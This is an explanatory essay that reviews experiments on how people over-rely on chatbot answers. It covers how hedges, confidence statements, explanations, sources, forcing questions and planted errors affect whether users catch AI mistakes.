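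The researchers then had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. To simulate a chatbot that hedges when it should, they kept only the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. With these explanations, people came closer to the model's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. When they chose a different answer from the model, they were right only 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. A hedge can prompt people to check an answer, but they also need a way to check it. Kim's participants could search the internet, which may be why hedges helped them more.

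Most users see only what a chatbot writes, and current models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *BAS* (2026) found that large models were almost perfectly calibrated on multiple-choice medical questions. On open-ended factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 49 to 84 percentage points across the models tested. People rarely give a chatbot answer options when they ask for a fact, so the open-ended result is probably closer to ordinary use.

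Better models don't always give more reliable confidence estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer generally did better, but newer models did not always improve on older ones. Two models outscored the human tester.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so high confidence mostly indicated which model had answered. The task was narrow, and the result may not hold for more ordinary questions.

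A model's stated confidence also depends on how someone asks for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared as their own than as the user's. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" straight after it answers may therefore produce an inflated figure. The paper recommends putting the answer in the user's message instead. Users also can't easily learn a rule such as "check anything below 80 per cent". *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a threshold set with one prompt may not work with another.

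### Length, fluency and manner

Longer answers make people more confident in a chatbot. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were most confident in the long explanations and least confident in the third version, but the long explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment measured confidence, so it doesn't show whether people would also check long answers less.

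Confident wording has a large effect on whether people rely on an answer when they have little else to judge it by. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers to trivia questions 4 per cent of the time when the answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 per cent when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88 per cent when it began "I'm sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

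Kim's participants, by contrast, still agreed with about 73 per cent of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Those answers then gave an explanation with links, which may have restored much of the confidence the hedge had removed. The tasks also differed in other ways that could account for the contrast.

The evidence on fluency is weaker. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged several chatbots' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well written. But the rounds used different tasks and scoring methods, and nobody saw the same errors in clumsy prose. An experiment to measure the effect of fluency would have to vary the quality of the writing and keep the content the same.

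A friendly chatbot may also make people check less, but this is still a conjecture. *Rel-A.I* (2024) studied how context, including human-like cues, changes people's reliance on the same expression of confidence. Human-like cues differ somewhat from warmth, and reliance is not a direct measure of checking.

In the simulated cockpit, people supervised a monitor less well when its performance was constant than when it varied. A chatbot's steady, confident tone might have a similar effect, even if its accuracy varies a great deal between subjects. But the cockpit experiments varied the monitor's performance, not the way its output was presented. A direct test would give two groups the same answers and record what each group looked up. One group would get the answers in a uniform tone, and the other would get them with varying expressions of confidence that were unrelated to accuracy.

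### What hedging costs

Hedges can also lead people to reject right answers. In Kim's experiment, an impersonal hedge lowered the share of people who answered correctly from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent when the AI was right, and raised it from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent when the AI was wrong. On these figures, impersonal hedges raise overall accuracy only if more than about 43 per cent of hedged answers are wrong. First-person hedges lowered the share by 3.0 points on right answers and raised it by 8.4 points on wrong ones, so their threshold is about 26 per cent.

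In the example of 100 answers, 40 per cent of the well-placed hedges fell on errors, enough to justify the first-person wording but not quite the impersonal one. Hedging on all 100 would lower accuracy with either wording. These rough estimates leave out the general increase in care that Kim's first-person hedges seem to have produced. On the questions the AI got right, neither group did worse than people who saw no hedges.

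People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of five, compared with 3.25 for people who saw none. This gives companies a commercial reason to make their chatbots sound sure. Microsoft, where most of Kim's co-authors worked, still recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with users.

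People could also get used to hedges and stop heeding them, as they may with permission prompts. The NDIA presentation cites Okamura and Yamada (2020) for the guideline that a system should show such cues only when a person's trust clearly needs correcting. A chatbot that follows this advice would have to tell from a person's behaviour when they were trusting it too much.

Kim's participants saw only four hedges each, too few to show whether people stop noticing them. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, most said it couldn't answer the question, but a few thought it was avoiding blame or had to add a caveat to any medical advice. Someone who believes either of these last two explanations will treat a hedge much like the standing notice, even when there is good reason to doubt that particular answer.

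## Interfaces that prompt a check or make it easier

Users can see from a hedge that an answer may be wrong, but they still have to do the checking. Designers can also change the interface around the answer. They can make people form their own view before seeing the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. They can put evidence beside the answer, so that people can check it faster or find more errors. They can also plant errors, so that people see mistakes often enough to keep looking for them.

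### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some doctors use a checklist or pause before settling on a diagnosis, to make themselves reconsider a quick judgement. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

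The ordinary designs showed the suggestion at once. The forcing designs made people choose for themselves before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary designs followed its choice of which ingredient to remove 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people using the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. But people without any AI picked it 49 per cent of the time for the same meals, so forcing undid less than half of the harm. For the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

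Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57 per cent) as without it (56 per cent). Since the AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that people using the forcing designs did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. Some of them may have stuck to a wrong choice of their own. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly summarises the wider research as showing that such measures reduce overreliance without making people's reliance more appropriate.

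Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex. They trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system, but these differences were significant only among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking (a trait psychologists call need for cognition). According to Buçinca and colleagues, these people also benefited most. Their overreliance fell from 77 to 57 per cent, while the fall from 50 to 37 per cent among the others was not significant. The researchers worry that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. However, when the AI was wrong, the share who picked the right ingredient rose by similar amounts, 21 points in one group and 17 in the other, so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed.

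### Questions about an AI's plan

Many newer AI systems show a plan before or alongside their work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the five contained deliberate errors. Before giving their final verdict, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, another answered questions about what would happen if one of its steps changed, a third answered both sets, and a control group answered neither.

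Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, and those who were asked "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in overreliance. The paper recommends questions about assumptions, but none of the three groups that answered questions did significantly better than the control group. The questions did not significantly increase the workload participants reported. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful than the questions about assumptions, so their opinion was a poor guide to which questions worked better.

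This result is less certain because a further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that people asked about assumptions gave less accurate feedback than the control group. But that analysis also found higher accuracy on the flawed outputs, where the raw figures show lower accuracy, so its results may have been coded backwards. There were also only 45 people in the assumptions group, compared with 60 in the control group. Since the researchers assigned people to the groups in turn, more must have dropped out of the assumptions group, and those who stayed may have been more patient.

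An interface that makes people click or type before continuing can't make them compare the answer with the evidence. Islam and colleagues tested a literature-review system with compulsory approval stages, and about a third of its users still said they would trust its reports unchecked. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing functions can even make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. Someone who has answered three questions about a plan may feel that they have checked it.

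### Explanations that are easier to check than the task

In many experiments, explanations have left overreliance unchanged or increased it, even though an explanation could help people notice errors by showing where the reasoning fails. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, they may accept the answer without doing either.

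One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people could reject the suggestion by following the line instead of solving the maze.

The drawn route had no clear effect on overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which had 50 squares on each side. When the AI described the route in words such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong exits than with the drawn line, and about as many as with no explanation. The words contained the same information but took much longer to compare with the maze.

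People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. These results fit the cost-of-checking formula and suggest that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, although Vasconcelos and colleagues did not measure whether participants weighed the effort consciously.

In a small exploratory study, the line showing a program's suggested route turned blue after it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. If each person saw three wrong suggestions, as the design implies, the result is consistent with people accepting up to about 7 per cent of them. A program that can tell when its route has gone through a wall could look for another exit, so the blue line is a better model for systems that can detect a problem but not fix it, such as a chatbot that finds that a source it cited doesn't exist.

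Even the plain drawn line always had a visible fault when the exit was wrong, whereas a chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer may have none. A language model can support a false answer with invented details that look just like true ones, and reading them more carefully won't reveal the error. The participants had also practised with the AI and seen it make mistakes, which may have taught them what to look for.

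### Sources and explanations from a language model

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what people do with a chatbot's explanations and sources. They asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and gave them access to answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared these answers in 2024 using ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

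| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct final answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with an answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, which is what an aid to checking should do. People still agreed with about two-thirds of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own.

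Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When people had sources but no explanation, they clicked a link for about 28 per cent of the wrong answers. If the whole 10-point fall in agreement came from the times they clicked, agreement would have fallen by about 36 points in those cases. That is plausible, since 45 participants wrote that they had given a different answer from Theta's when it conflicted with the sources. But others treated links as a sign of quality whether or not they opened them. Sources also raised people's confidence even when Theta was wrong, which is a drawback, especially for people who never open a link.

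The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that often found inaccurate sources and claims the sources did not support. A link to a page that doesn't support the answer could still reassure someone who never opens it.

Three of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. With only three contradictory explanations, all for different questions from the consistent ones, the questions themselves could explain some of the gap. An interface that highlighted contradictions would make them easier to find, but it wouldn't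 help people notice errors in answers with consistent explanations.

An interface can show evidence beside the AI's output instead of the usual link, so that people don't have to click to see it. In a fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that this greatly increased people's engagement with sources. Participants also treated the evidence as their most important consideration, whether or not they saw an explanation. But people can engage with sources and still miss an error, as did the students who opened every reading and followed a wrong diagnosis.

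### Documents, passages and AI explanations compared

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured error detection more directly. They asked 162 people to judge whether an AI had correctly extracted details, such as where a study took place and what it found, from articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the AI's answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

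People given the AI explanation were fastest but accepted 86.5 per cent of the answers, when only about 70 per cent were right. They were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from each group's average accuracy and acceptance rate.

| Shown with the answer | Average time for a correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers detected |
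|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

People with the explanation missed many errors, but this was hard to see from their overall accuracy because they did so well on right answers. It would be even harder to see if errors were rarer. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, people with the explanation would miss about 30 errors, and people with the passages about 10. But people with the passages would also reject about 150 right answers, compared with about 18 for people with the explanation. Which is better depends on whether missing one error is worse than having to recheck several right answers. People might also reject fewer answers if they knew that errors were rare.

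Passages have another drawback, because three paragraphs may leave out information a person needs. When an answer was a list or a summary of several parts of the article, people with the whole article were the most accurate, but not significantly more accurate than people with passages. For short facts, such as a location, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

The experiment may not have been a fair test of AI explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the same model that had extracted the answers also wrote the explanations. The researchers had told it to justify each answer, though it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. The model was also fairly small, and the researchers had set it to do little reasoning. Participants may have relied on the explanations so heavily because they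 believed the answers had been independently checked. A model that really checked the answer against the article might have helped them.

The researchers also had to instruct the same small model to produce plausible mistakes, because it had extracted all 15 facts correctly. This matters for judging current systems, since in ordinary use people would see far fewer errors on such an easy task and might look less carefully.

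People who reported more trust in the AI also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. They rated their trust afterwards, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, and Irons and colleagues note that accepting more answers may have led them to think the AI was more accurate.

A different task produced nearly the opposite result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. People given a language model's explanations corrected the AI's wrong answers 47.5 per cent of the time, the highest rate of the four kinds of support. Overall, they answered 72.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60 per cent for the AI alone. The percentages and ratings are consistent with groups of only 20 people, so the exact gaps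 are uncertain.

The difference may be whether people had something to check the explanation against. An LSAT question contains the argument or passage needed to judge the answer, so an explanation can direct the reader to the relevant part, like the line drawn on the maze. People answering an obscure factual question have nothing to compare an explanation with. This would also explain why Irons's participants, who could no longer see the article, did badly with explanations. An experimenter could test this by giving people the same explanations with and without the source text.

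An interface can also show people an alternative answer, or a case for and against the AI's claim. Someone who sees two conflicting arguments has to compare them instead of just accepting what is on the screen. Irons and colleagues cite experiments on checking claims in which such contrasting explanations seemed to reduce overreliance but not eliminate it. However, this gives people more to read, and equally convincing arguments for both sides could make them doubt a right answer.

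### Planted errors

Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon in a bag. To keep them in practice, some X-ray machines use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a harmless bag. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) says employers can use these images to train and assess screeners, and to improve their detection by showing them rare threats more often. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) cites evidence that the technique improves screeners' attention and threat detection. Both are engineering papers that mention this evidence only briefly, so they are a weak basis for judging the size or duration of the benefit.

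An employer could also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors its staff miss. Suppose a company plants 40 errors in AI-written documents and its reviewers catch 30 of them. If real errors are equally hard to find, the reviewers probably catch about 75 per cent of those too, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 86 per cent. If they have caught 60 real errors, they have probably missed about 20 more.

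Researchers have planted errors in the output of AI assistants. Anthropic inserted a dangerous command among routine permission prompts, Ghosh's team put mistakes into plans and drafts, and Irons's team used false facts. These experiments measured how many planted errors people caught, not whether encountering them makes people better at catching real errors later. The closest evidence comes from the Berlin simulation, where students who had experienced missed alarms in training looked harder for faults that set off no alarm but did not check diagnoses more carefully. If planted errors work the same way, they would have to include each kind of mistake that matters.

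A planted error in text is also riskier than a picture of a gun added to a baggage scan. The picture disappears from the screen and the bag is still harmless, but a user who misses a planted wrong dose may remember it or copy it into another document. The system would have to reveal the error immediately and block any action based on it. Planting errors therefore seems more practical for a company that reviews many documents or code changes than for someone asking a chatbot about their own medicine.

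Planted errors also have to look real. The cargo review warns that inserted threats can carry telltale visual cues, so screeners may learn to spot those cues instead of the weapon. For the same reason, Irons's team edited their false answers to match the true ones in format and level of detail. Convincing planted errors can also make the AI seem less reliable than it is. Telling reviewers which errors were planted would help them separate the AI's own error rate from the planted one.

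In a proper test, experimenters would randomly assign reviewers to receive planted errors or none, and promptly tell them about any they missed. Some weeks later, they would compare how many errors of other kinds each group caught. They would also have to measure the time spent and count the correct outputs each group rejected, since reviewers who had become suspicious of everything would also catch more errors.

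### Tools that disappear and tools that show their limits

Most of these designs draw attention to the tool, which goes against an influential idea in computing. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in the early 1990s that the best technology blends into everyday life until people use it without noticing. Advocates of "seamful" design think a system should sometimes show its seams, the places where it is patchy or uncertain, so that people can allow for them. The signal strength indicator on a phone is a small example.

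The best argument for Weiser's view is that people have limited attention and want to use it for something other than the tool. When the mouse malfunctioned in the dot-herding game, students nearly stopped counting. A tool that interrupted its users to flag every uncertain result would distract them in a similar way all day, mostly when nothing was wrong. People would also learn to ignore the interruptions, as some developers do with permission prompts. If errors are rare and do little harm, a tool that doesn't interrupt may serve people better, even though they miss some of its mistakes.

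The best argument for seamful design is that people can't sensibly decide when to check a tool that looks the same whether its output is reliable or a guess. The Royal Majesty's radar map, for example, gave the officers no reason to check their position by other means when the ship lost its satellite signal.

However, the ship's GPS receiver did have a visible seam, in small letters that the officers overlooked. The blue line in the maze was much harder to ignore because it changed what people were using to choose an exit. The officers might have noticed if the ship's track had turned into a broken line when the receiver lost its signal, although people in the cockpit simulation missed faults even on gauges laid over their main display. Showing a limit is therefore not enough, and the display probably also has to change what the person does next, much as a breakdown does.

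For a chatbot, this could mean leaving a gap where it has no reliable figure, so that the user has to look it up. If the chatbot instead stated a figure confidently with a faint warning beside it, the user could copy the figure without checking. The gap is more annoying, though, and it would waste time whenever the chatbot's figure would have been right.

### Staying smooth until a check is worth its cost

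Buçinca and colleagues suggest interrupting people with forcing functions only in the small fraction of cases where a system predicts that the interruption would substantially improve the final decision. The prediction would take account of the AI's uncertainty and the user's motivation to think hard.

The study's results give a rough idea of when interrupting people would help. Forcing raised the share of people who picked the right ingredient by about 19 points when the AI was wrong, and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. By the break-even formula used earlier for aids, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI's chance of being wrong is more than about one in five. The study's AI was wrong one time in four, only slightly above that, which explains why forcing everyone on every meal achieved so little. If a system could pick out the suggestions with an even chance of being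 wrong, forcing would raise accuracy on those by about 7 points. These figures leave out the user's time and would differ for another task.

Such a system would have to identify which of its answers are doubtful, and a language model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to that. An interruption also helps only users who can check the answer and would not have done so anyway, and it can worry those who have no way to check.

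An interface that interrupts people only when the system's confidence is low could make them more careless the rest of the time, just as an answer without a hedge might. A designer could guard against this by asking people to check a few randomly chosen answers that the system did not flag. If people checked carefully, the results would show how often unflagged answers were wrong. Planted errors among the unflagged answers would show whether people were still checking when nothing prompted them to.
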